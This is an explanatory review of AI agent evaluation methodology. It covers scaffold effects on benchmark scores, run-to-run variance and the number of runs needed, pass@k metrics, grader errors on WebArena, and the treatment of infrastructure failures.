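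Letting models make a decision does not always reveal differences between them. At L1, the models could skip a failed request, but they never did in 120 episodes.

Leaving too much of the work to the model can also distort its score. Llama collected about 83% of the records at L1 but submitted an empty file at L2, where it had to write them all out itself. Its score of zero therefore partly reflects difficulty with copying out a long list. A sixth task was excluded because its 750 records were too long for a single submission.

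The tasks cover only one invented data service and five kinds of fault. To check the effect on another benchmark, the authors ran three models on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, using its four built-in scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved the same model's score by up to 0.267, and GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold but came last in another. With 15 tasks per combination of model and scaffold, 0.267 is only four tasks, and the differences were not statistically significant. The original ComtradeBench is an extreme case, and there is no evidence yet of how many other benchmarks resemble it.

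### When the scaffold gets in the way

On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from research papers, the scaffold had the opposite effect. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's specialised scaffold, and 78% when Nicholas Carlini then ran it with Claude Code. The score rose to 95% after the leaderboard's team checked the remaining failures by hand, accepted several answers that the grader had rejected, and dropped a task whose data was no longer online.

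In Anthropic's example of the strict grading, the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Judging by the order in which the team made the changes, the scaffold accounts for 36 of the 53 points and the grading for 17.

Claude Code did not help every model. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 44% to 62% with Claude Code, but Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with CORE-Agent. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models for Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Higher spending did not explain Opus 4.5's gain, since the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists $87 for its run with Claude Code and $169 for the standard run, which scored 42%.

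Later results fit neither explanation well. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected the benchmark's errors, removed shortcuts and added ten tasks, for a total of 39. They then tested three models with several scaffolds. These are the numbers of failed tasks:

| Model | Developer's scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 (Claude Code) | 7 | 7 |
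| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 (Claude Code) | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 at high effort, 2 at medium (Codex) | 6 | 19 |

Opus 4.6, which is newer than Opus 4.5, solved every task with CORE-Agent, the scaffold that had seemed to hold strong models back. For Opus 4.5, the gap between Claude Code and CORE-Agent shrank from 36 points to less than 8. The two gaps are not directly comparable because the tasks and reasoning settings had changed, but some of the original 36 points may have come from faulty tasks that penalised CORE-Agent more than Claude Code.

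CORE-Agent also shows that using the same scaffold for every model can mislead. An evaluator who used only CORE-Agent would have reported 100% for Opus 4.6 and 51% for GPT-5.4. With OpenCode, GPT-5.4 was one task ahead. Each combination of model and scaffold had only one run, and GPT-5.4's effort setting varied, but a 19-task gap is too large to dismiss as noise.

The causes of the 56 failures differed between scaffolds. With CORE-Agent, 14 of 26 failures came from choosing the wrong measure or calculating it wrongly. With OpenCode, 9 of 20 were timeouts, and another 6 came from software packages that would not install. Opus 4.5 failed seven tasks with each of these scaffolds, but only one task was common to both sets. Rerunning an unchanged agent would also have changed some outcomes, so the scaffolds did not cause all of this difference.

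CORE-Agent often led models to use less reliable methods. GPT-5.4 read its answer from an image of a figure in 56% of episodes with CORE-Agent, compared with 1% with Codex. Agents that read a figure because the paper's code would not run were right only about half the time. Across all scaffolds, agents succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired the original code and 68% of the time when they rewrote it from scratch.

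At least one failure began with a fault in the test setup. On a task with CORE-Agent, the links to the paper's data pointed to a folder that did not exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the published result and submitted the wrong number. Opus 4.6 found that its links pointed to another episode's folder, repaired them and passed. A score can therefore depend on how well a model handles an unintended fault in the setup.

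### Standardise the scaffold or disclose it?

Zhu and colleagues want a common standard for comparing models that would fix how the scaffold calls the model, builds prompts, stores history and reads tool calls. Benchmark designers would still choose the tasks, tools and websites. The scaffold's details matter because, for example, a strict scaffold rejects a tool call with a stray comma, while a lenient one repairs it and continues.

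Zhu and colleagues say that a standard would apply only to tests of models, and that developers could still build their products as they like. This is their reply to the usual objection that a standard would slow down the development of better scaffolds. They also propose numbered versions of the standard so that it can keep up with new models, with no comparison of scores across versions.

The CORE-Bench results are a more serious difficulty. Zhu and colleagues recommend smolagents, an open-source library for building agents, as a reference, and they cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard as proof that a shared scaffold is practical. The leaderboard's team built CORE-Agent with smolagents. GPT-5.4's poor result may be due to CORE-Agent's instructions or its broken links rather than the library, but it shows that using the same scaffold for every model does not make a comparison fair. The team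 had assumed that models and scaffolds were largely independent, but after the Opus 4.5 result it began to consider scaffolds suited to particular models.

Zhang and colleagues ask instead that every score be published with a card disclosing the machine and budget, tools, context handling, control loop, logs, checks and permissions. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for a code-quality benchmark does part of this by listing the model, scaffold, scaffold version and effort level in each row. GPT-6 Astra solved 16.3% of the benchmark's checkpoints at its highest listed effort and 14.8% at medium effort, but the two rows also list different versions of Codex. Without the version column, a reader might attribute the whole difference to effort.

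Disclosure helps readers notice an unfair comparison but doesn't make it fair. If model A scored 60% with one scaffold and model B scored 57% with another, readers couldn't tell which model is better even from two complete cards. A developer could also try twenty scaffolds and publish a full description of the one that happened to score highest. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent such selection. For ranking models, they require either one fixed scaffold or a crossed design in addition to the card.

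The two proposals are therefore more similar than their titles suggest, and the evidence supports disclosing the scaffold more firmly than it supports adopting a single standard one. Disclosure takes little effort and helps with every kind of claim. A controlled comparison needs a fixed scaffold, but an evaluator should test the models with at least two scaffolds before making a general claim about them.

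When testing every model in every scaffold is too expensive, the evaluator can run each model in one common scaffold and in its developer's own. For six models from six developers, this takes 12 combinations instead of the 42 needed to cover all seven scaffolds. If one model does much better in its own scaffold, the evaluator can read the trajectories from the common one to see whether a missing tool, a rejected format or a broken link lowered its score.

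## How many runs a comparison needs

An agent's score changes from one run to the next even when the model, scaffold, machine and tasks stay the same. To compare two agents, an evaluator has to know how large this chance variation is and how many runs it takes to tell a real difference from chance.

### Why identical set-ups give different results

Much of the variation between runs starts with how a model generates text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature 0, the software instead always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time, but the answers often differ.

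Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor gives identical results. Many people nonetheless blame these processors for inconsistent results, because they run calculations in parallel and may add up the outputs in whatever order they finish.

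The main cause is the changing load on the server, according to a passage from the analysis quoted by the programmer Willison. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how it does the calculation. The probabilities for one evaluator's prompt can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the model. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this is enough to change which one the software picks. Thinking Machines has published code that removes the dependence on batch size, but an evaluator who uses a provider's model can't install it on the provider's servers.

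The environment also adds variation. For example, a page may load so slowly that the agent takes its screenshot before the price appears. Scores can also vary when a model grades the runs. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with images and tools, grading the same trajectories three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points for two models.

### How one early difference spreads

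A single different token can change the rest of an episode. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes two episodes in which the model Qwen3-32B tried to add a function to Django, a Python web framework, at temperature 0. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then it wrote "Let me search" in one episode and "Let me check" in the other. After "search", it looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. After "check", it looked through a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

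One pair of episodes can't prove that the wording caused the failure, because early splits are normal. With DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, half of the compared pairs had split by token 5 at temperature 1.0 and by token 56 at temperature 0. Across the models, the split typically came within the first 1% of the trajectory. Temperature 0 only delays the split, and the two attempts still have nearly the whole episode in which to diverge.

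### Ten runs of each agent

The same study measured how much this matters for scores. The team tested three open models with two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at each model's recommended temperature and at 0. It ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories. The team wrote one of the scaffolds, nano-agent, itself, so none of the models had trained with it. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, had trained with the other scaffold, R2E-Gym.

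These are the average scores, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
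| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, so a developer who ran an agent only once could have reported a score anywhere between those two runs. The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 in four of the six comparisons and the same in the other two. With ten runs each, those increases could be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that temperature 0 makes scores more stable.

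Setting the temperature to 0 for reproducibility changed what the test measured, and it reversed the ranking of two models. On nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, a drop many times larger than the noise, while Devstral-2 hardly changed. On R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview led Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures but trailed it by 3.1 points at temperature 0.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, even where the average stays the same. In his example, a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. At temperature 0, each chance becomes either 0% or 100%. The noise between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, and extra runs cannot reduce it.

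### One success in several attempts, or success every time

An agent that scores 50% may solve half the tasks every time, or every task half the time. Two further measures tell these cases apart. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* episodes succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all of them do. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability *p*,

pass@1 = *p*

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

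pass^k = *p*ᵏ

The evaluator doesn't know *p* and has to estimate these values from *n* episodes, of which *c* succeeded. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose an agent orders the phone case correctly in six of ten episodes, so pass@1 is 60%. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten episodes. Four of these contain only failures, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 97%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. Cubing 0.6 would give 22% for pass^3. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this shortcut gives values that are too high on average.

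For a whole benchmark, the evaluator calculates the measure for each task and then averages the results. Applying the formula to the average score instead can give very inaccurate results. DeepSWE-preview's average score of 34.4% on R2E-Gym would give a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. The actual values were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

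Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one working solution is enough, and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time. Pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked. The choice of metric can also affect whether a comparison shows a difference between two models. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. Pass@1 rose by 4 to 15 points in the five areas tested, but the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same. The training seems to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

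### These tasks or tasks like them

If an agent scores 65% in one run of 500 tasks, the uncertainty of that score depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure performance on those 500 tasks or on the wider population of similar tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*.

The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an average. For *T* tasks and *n* runs, let *pᵢ* be the agent's success probability on task *i*. Let *v* be the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which reflects chance within each task, and let *u* be the variance of *pᵢ* between tasks. Then

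standard error for these tasks = √[*v* / (*nT*)]

standard error for similar tasks = √[*u*/*T* + *v*/(*nT*)]

More runs shrink only the terms with *v*. The *u* term shrinks only with more tasks.

With a single run, the formula for similar tasks reduces to the binomial standard error, which needs nothing but the score:

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 500) = 0.021

A score of 65% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.1 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 61% to 69%. This interval includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so it is too wide for a claim about these 500 tasks alone. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the 60,000-trajectory study, then one run's standard error for these tasks is 1.5 points. Subtracting the variances (2.13² − 1.5² ≈ 1.5²) leaves about 1.5 points for the choice of tasks, which in this example matters as much as chance between runs.

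Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises error bars that cover only the variation between runs, because most evaluations are meant to support conclusions about tasks outside the benchmark. In one of his examples, model A gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and model B gets 52, and each gives the same answers on every run. Repeated runs would show no variation, but another 100 questions could easily put A ahead.

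The wider formula also has a weakness, because it assumes that the benchmark's developers drew the tasks independently from the population of interest, which they have rarely done. Milletarì and Kundu acknowledge that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Related tasks, such as several bugs from one repository, also provide less information than unrelated ones. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

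A common mistake is to treat every episode as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 episodes each. Counting all 400 episodes as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure for similar tasks was 7.3.

### Nine runs for a two-point difference

To plan a comparison, the evaluator needs the standard deviation between runs, *σ*, and the smallest difference worth detecting, *Δ*. The number of runs per agent is

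*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²*σ*² / *Δ*²

For a test at the 5% level, which reports a difference between two equal agents 5% of the time, *z*₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, which means detecting a real difference of size *Δ* in 80% of experiments, *z*₂ is 0.84. With *σ* at 1.5 points and *Δ* at 2,

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × 1.5² / 2² = 8.8

So each agent needs nine runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number, and a one-point difference takes 36. The table continues the example of an agent at 65% on 500 tasks, with all figures in points:

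| Runs per agent | Standard error of one score, these tasks | Standard error of one score, similar tasks | Smallest detectable difference, these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 36 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, only the agent differs between them, run scores follow a normal distribution, and both agents have the same known standard deviation. The scores in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* passed a test for normality in 11 of 12 configurations, though ten runs are too few for a strict test. An evaluator who has to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs needs about ten runs instead of nine.

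The nine runs also support a claim only about these 500 tasks. To extend the claim to similar tasks, Miller adds a term for how much the gap between the agents varies from task to task. If the gap in success probability has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, the number of runs needed rises from nine to 15. If the standard deviation is 20 points, no number of runs is enough, and the evaluator needs more tasks.

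If each agent were run only once, an agent that is really two points worse would score higher about 17% of the time. A statistically significant result would also overstate the difference, because the measured gap would have to be at least 4.2 points, more than twice the true gap.

Small comparisons are even less reliable on a single task, because nothing averages out across tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six combinations of scaffold and model for 52 episodes each. A typical combination varied more between its own episodes than the six averages differed from each other. When they compared scaffolds on the same model, the weaker one had the higher average in 28% to 44% of all possible draws of three episodes per scaffold. They estimate that telling two scaffolds apart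 would have taken roughly 39 to 113 episodes of each.

### Comparing agents task by task

When both agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one agent's result from the other's on each task. If *dᵢ* is the difference on task *i*, averaged over runs, the standard error of the overall difference is

SD(*dᵢ*) / √*T*

A *paired comparison* subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each task. It works because tasks that are hard for one agent are usually hard for the other, and the subtraction removes this shared difficulty.

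Suppose that, of 500 tasks, agents A and B both solve 290, neither solves 140, only A solves 40 and only B solves 30. A scores 66% and B scores 64%. The standard error of the difference is 3.0 points if calculated from the two totals alone. The paired standard error, which compares the agents task by task, is 1.7 points. Matching that precision without pairing would take more than three times as many tasks. Even with pairing, A's two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

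Pairing and repeated runs work best together. Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval's 164 programming problems for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging repeated runs lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing helps only when the claim extends to similar tasks, because the standard error for a claim about the tested tasks alone already leaves out differences in difficulty.

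*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a paired test with only one run per agent isn't enough, because a small p-value describes those two runs and can't establish that the methods differ. This seems too strict when the episodes are independent, since each task's outcome already includes random variation. The objection is right when something affects a whole run, such as an hour of poor service from the model's provider, because the two runs then contain only one observation of that influence for each agent, however many tasks they cover.

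### Alternating the agents

Alternating the agents, also called *interleaving*, keeps such an influence from favouring one of them. The evaluator divides the work into short blocks, and in each block both agents attempt the same tasks on the same machines, in random order and with separate copies of the websites. Most of the effect of a slow hour at the provider then cancels when the evaluator subtracts one agent's results from the other's within each block.

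Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had every machine run every combination, so no agent had a faster computer. But they tested a larger model a day after the smaller one. The larger model scored higher by about seven standard errors, and some of that gain could have come from a change at the provider between the two days. This was unlikely, because the larger model's scores didn't drift during its own runs, and a small earlier test, in which both models ran over the same period, had shown a similar gain. The researchers still couldn't rule out a provider change, a problem they could have avoided by interleaving the two models' runs.

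### Episodes that share a fault

The formulas assume independent episodes, but a fault shared by several episodes makes their outcomes correlated. Suppose 500 episodes run on 25 machines, 20 on each, and outcomes on the same machine have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the score is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what the formula gives, so the 500 episodes give only as much precision as about 172 independent ones.

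The evaluator should record the machine, provider and time of every episode, and group episodes by whatever they share when calculating the standard error. The evaluator can also check for a shared fault by estimating the standard deviation between runs in two ways, from the total scores and from the variation within each task. If the estimate from the totals is clearly larger, something is probably affecting whole runs. When there is no such fault, the estimate from the tasks is far more precise. In a simulation by Wang with 100 tasks and five runs, the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the tasks.

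More runs reduce noise but not bias, so they can make a confound more misleading. Suppose two agents are equally good, but a tight memory limit or an incomplete reset lowers agent B's score by three points in every run. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, an evaluator who runs each agent once has a 29% chance of finding a significant difference and wrongly concluding that B is worse. With nine runs each, the chance rises to 99%.

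### When nine runs cost too much

Nine runs of SWE-bench Verified take 4,500 episodes per agent, which many groups can't afford. The team that produced the 60,000 trajectories used about 3,500 hours of GPU time for the two models it hosted itself. The team accepts that cost is a valid concern, particularly for universities, but argues that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run. There are also cheaper designs.

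The simplest way to need fewer runs is to look for larger differences. If only a five-point gap would change the decision, two runs per agent are enough when the standard deviation is 1.5 points. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks early in an agent's development, when each change tends to have a large effect. An evaluator who can do only three runs can still publish the scores with their standard errors and report a two-point gap as a tie.

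When the claim is about similar tasks, covering more tasks is better than repeating a few. In the example above, running 500 tasks once each gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Running 100 of those tasks five times each also takes 500 episodes, but gives a standard error of 3.7 points.

Extra runs reduce noise most on tasks where the outcome varies. In *AgentLens* (2026), which tests coding agents on realistic projects, five identical runs gave the same pass or fail result on 16 of 32 test cases and mixed results on the other 16.

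Saving runs this way can bias the score. Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is 80%, and the evaluator runs it twice, adding eight more episodes only if the two results disagree. The estimate then averages 88%, because two early successes end the evaluation with a score of 100%. The evaluator should use the first episodes only to decide how many more each task needs, calculate the score from new episodes, and give every task equal weight. Stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant causes a similar problem, so the evaluator has to fix the number of runs in advance or adjust the significance test for repeated looks.

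A user who wants one good program, such as a company, doesn't need to rank agents and can instead let one agent try several times and keep the best result. In the flight-delay task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected programs that broke the rules, then kept whichever of three attempts scored best on data the agents were allowed to see. On separate data, this raised the median quality by about three-quarters of the typical standard deviation between episodes, although three attempts were far too few to show which agent was better.

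## Grading the result, counting failed episodes and publishing the record

After the runs finish, the evaluator must decide which episodes succeeded, how to treat those cut short by equipment failures, and how much of the record to publish. The first two decisions can change the score by several points even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. Other people can check for this only if the evaluator publishes enough of the record.

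### How one episode can both pass and fail

In the phone-case task, suppose the agent orders the right case, has it sent to the office, clicks "continue shopping" and reports that the total came to $14.00. Four graders could check this episode in different ways:

| What the grader checks | Verdict here | How it can go wrong elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer, which must contain "14 dollars" | Fail, because the agent wrote "$14.00" | A search for "14" also accepts "$140" |
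| The final page, which must be the order confirmation | Fail, because the agent has left that page | A redesign moves the element that the grader looks for |
| The shop's database, which must contain one matching order | Pass | It can't grade a question whose answer changes nothing on the site |
| The recorded network traffic, which must contain the order request | Pass | The agent orders by a route that the grader doesn't recognise |

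The database is usually the best evidence of whether an agent completed a task that changes something on the site. If the task is to answer a question, the grader has to compare text, so the evaluator should tell the agent which format to use for its answer.

Network traffic consists of the browser's requests and the server's replies. *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, from ServiceNow, the software company behind BrowserGym, describes recordings of this traffic that include each message's address, type and content, and a code showing whether the server accepted the request. The evaluator can grade a recording after shutting down the website, and a new page design doesn't affect the recording.

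The weakness of this method is that it relies on the agent working through the browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested Baya, an agent that can create a forum post through the site's programming interface. This creates a real post without the browser request that the grader is set to detect. Baya's developers therefore kept WebArena's older checks of the answer or the website's state where those existed.

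A grader's settings can also affect the result. According to ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator*, the traffic grader checks only the last matching request by default. An agent that ordered a red case by mistake and then the correct blue one could pass, whereas a database check for exactly one order would fail it.

Some evaluators let a model judge the episode. *Surfer 2* (2025) graded WebArena using the final page's address and content, together with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. A model can accept a correct answer in unexpected wording, but its verdicts may change with its version, its prompt and the evidence it receives. The WebArena scores in *Surfer 2* follow different rules from those produced by the benchmark's original grader.

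### How often graders are wrong

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) compared graders with human experts in *AgentRewardBench*, a collection of 1,302 web-agent trajectories. When the benchmarks' rule-based graders passed an episode, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. But these graders passed only 55.9% of the episodes that the experts considered successful. They therefore passed about two-thirds as many episodes as the experts did (55.9 / 83.8). Some benchmarks have repaired their graders since.

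Errors of this kind also shrink the differences between agents. If an agent really succeeds on a share *p* of its tasks, and the grader accepts a share *a* of real successes and a share *b* of real failures, the measured score is

*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)

The measured gap between two agents is then (*a* − *b*) times the real gap. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, *a* = 55.9% and *b* = 4.6% give the precision above. With these values, real success rates of 30% and 40% become measured scores of 20% and 25%. Detecting a five-point gap takes several times as many runs as detecting a ten-point gap.

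This formula preserves the ranking only if the grader has the same error rates for both agents. Suppose agents A and B each solve half the tasks, but the grader accepts 90% of A's correct answers and only 75% of B's because B writes full sentences. A then scores 45% and B scores 37.5%.

For *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four set-ups, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written guidance on how to do the task. Guidance was available for 143 of the tasks. People then reviewed every episode that the original grader had marked as failed.

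| Set-up | Successes by the grader | Successes after review | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no guidance | 49 | 58 | 5.5 |
| 15 steps, guidance | 49 | 61 | 7.3 |
| 25 steps, no guidance | 43 | 57 | 8.5 |
| 25 steps, guidance | 51 | 63 | 7.3 |

The agent passed six fewer tasks, according to the grader, when it was allowed ten more steps without guidance. After reviewers checked failed episodes, the difference fell to one task, so most of the apparent harm came from grading errors. The reviewers did not check the episodes that had passed, so their corrections could only raise scores, and any false successes remain. Each set-up also had only one episode per task, and the effect of the guidance was not statistically significant.

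Some episodes fail because the task is broken, and no grader could have passed them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* audited failed episodes from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The grader had rejected a success in 10.7% of the audited episodes, and in 21.7% of those from WebArena. The task was broken in another 4.7%. One OSWorld task, for example, required the battery level of a machine that had no battery data.

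### What WebArena Verified changed

El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025), in *WebArena Verified*, audited all 812 WebArena tasks. They kept the websites, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected graders that did not match their tasks. They also changed how grading works:

- *Structured answers.* The agent states whether it looked something up, changed something or only opened a page. It adds a status, such as success or "not found", and any data the task asked for.
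- *Comparison by data type.* The grader converts dates, prices and similar values to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan" matches "January". This replaces the search for a piece of text.
- *No judging models.* According to ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, the developers reworded tasks and specified answer formats until an exact comparison was possible.
- *Changes on the site.* The paper describes verifying the stored data behind the website. The released software relies on recorded network traffic for this.

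After the repair, false negatives fell by about 11% for the one baseline agent tested. How much the repair helps another agent depends on how often the old rules rejected that agent's correct answers.

The new rules also catch some false successes. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives the example of an agent that is asked to look up some data but only opens the page that contains it. The original grader checked the page and passed the episode. The new grader fails it because the agent never reported the data.

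Requiring a structured answer may test more than the task itself. An agent that finds the right figure but labels its work as "opening a page" fails, even though a customer would be satisfied. ServiceNow replies that modern models rarely have trouble producing the format. This is probably true of strong models, but an evaluator who tests small ones should count format errors separately.

Ishmam and Marino found that rule-based graders and a judging model can agree almost perfectly on tasks that suit both. On the trajectories they had collected for training, their graders and GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict 99.87% of the time. This agreement doesn't prove the verdicts were right, because both methods compared the answers with the same references.

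WebArena Verified keeps the agent's answer and the network recording, so an evaluator can regrade old episodes when the rules change. Each result includes checksums of the grading code and the task data. If two evaluators have different checksums, they did not use the same test.

Even a verified benchmark can exist in several versions. The paper describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, but the subset in the released package, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), has 258. Evaluators may also have to leave tasks out. *Web$hell* (2026) reports that it covers 789 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could not be downloaded. Readers can therefore work out that the missing tasks could change the share of all 812 tasks solved by at most 2.8 percentage points.

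### Count, drop or repeat

Sometimes there is nothing to grade because a container crashed or the model's provider stopped responding. Suppose that an agent attempts 100 tasks once each, with 60 successes, 30 failures of its own and 10 infrastructure failures. The evaluator has three choices:

- *Count them as failures.* The score is 60 out of 100, or 60%.
- *Drop them.* The score is 60 out of 90, or 66.7%.
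- *Repeat them.* If the ten tasks are like the others, about 6.7 of the repeats succeed, and the score again averages 66.7%.

Dropping interrupted episodes gives the same result as repeating them only if the faults occurred at random. Long episodes have more time for something to break, and they are often the difficult ones. If the agent would have solved only three of the ten interrupted tasks, repeating them gives 63%, while dropping them still gives 66.7%. The score without faults lies between 60%, if the agent would have solved none of the ten, and 70%, if it would have solved them all.

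The treatment of infrastructure failures can reverse a ranking. A second agent with 62 successes, 37 failures of its own and one infrastructure failure would lead the first by 62% to 60% if infrastructure failures count against the agents, but trail by 62.6% to 66.7% if the evaluator drops them. In Starace's GAIA study, leaving out the episodes with an interface fault widened the gap between two scaffolds from 14 to 28 points.

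Repeating failed episodes is the best choice for comparing models, because every agent is graded on the same tasks. Each repeat needs the full reset. Counting the failures makes sense when the claim is about a complete service, because customers lose their work whatever the cause. Dropping failed episodes is acceptable if there are few of them and the evaluator removes the same tasks for every agent.

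Evaluators also need to decide, before they see the results, what counts as an infrastructure failure. A container that never starts clearly does, but if an agent's own program exceeds a published memory limit, the failure is arguably the agent's. In Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues' experiments, an episode counted as a failure if the model did not produce a reply that the software could read within four attempts.

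Current evaluation programs handle unfinished tasks in different ways, sometimes for the same benchmark. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, compared how several programs handle a SWE-bench container that times out during the tests. The official software counts the task as failed. SWE-agent removes it from the submission, which reduces the total number of tasks, and a third program may retry it and succeed. WebArena's original code averages only over the tasks that finished, while OSWorld's scores a task as zero when its result file is missing.

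### Repeating only some failures

Repeating episodes biases the score if the evaluator chooses them by outcome. In the example, repeating the ten infrastructure failures gives an average score of 66.7%. If the evaluator also repeats ten of the agent's own failures because they look odd, and these repeats succeed at the same rate, the score rises to 73.3% only because the agent had a second chance at ten tasks. The real gain would be smaller because failures tend to be on hard tasks, but the bias always favours the agent.

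The same bias can arise even when the fault is real. Suppose an agent normally succeeds in two-thirds of episodes, but succeeded in only eight of the 20 during which the provider was slow. Repeating only the 12 failures would add about eight successes, for a total of 16, whereas repeating all 20 episodes would give about 13. The evaluator therefore has to repeat every episode that had the fault, such as every one in which a call took longer than a minute, and replace the old result whether it was good or bad.

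The rule for repeating episodes also has to be the same for every agent. A developer who investigates its own model's failures closely but accepts a competitor's without checking will find more faults that justify repeating its own model's episodes. Publishing the number of repeats per agent lets readers see this imbalance.

### Fifty repositories and 37 discrepancies

*Rollout Cards*, published in May 2026, is the broadest study of these practices. ("Rollout" is another word for an episode.) Masters and colleagues examined the code of 50 popular repositories for testing or training agents and models. None showed the main score together with the number of episodes that had failed, broken off or been skipped.

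The team sorted the repositories by how much they hide failures. Eleven let serious failures affect the score unnoticed, 31 drop or alter failed episodes without a visible count, and nine log the failures somewhere but not beside the score. (One repository is in two groups because two of its parts behave differently, so the counts add up to 51.) The team chose the repositories by category, not at random, so the counts don't show what share of all evaluation software has this problem. Outside the sample, though, WebArena Verified marks an episode as an error, not a failure, when the grader breaks, and Ishmam and Marino's graders also raise an error instead of giving a zero.

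Masters and colleagues also listed 37 discrepancies in reporting rules, 22 of them about task success, nine about tokens or cost and six about time. For one request to a Claude model, for example, two ways of counting stored text gave 260,421 and 130,213 tokens.

The list mixes stronger and weaker evidence. By the team's classification, only five of the 37 entries compare the same output under two rules. One of the five is a 15.6-point gap on SWE-bench Verified between SWE-agent and Agentless, both with GPT-4o. But the two scaffolds produced different solutions, so most of that gap has nothing to do with reporting.

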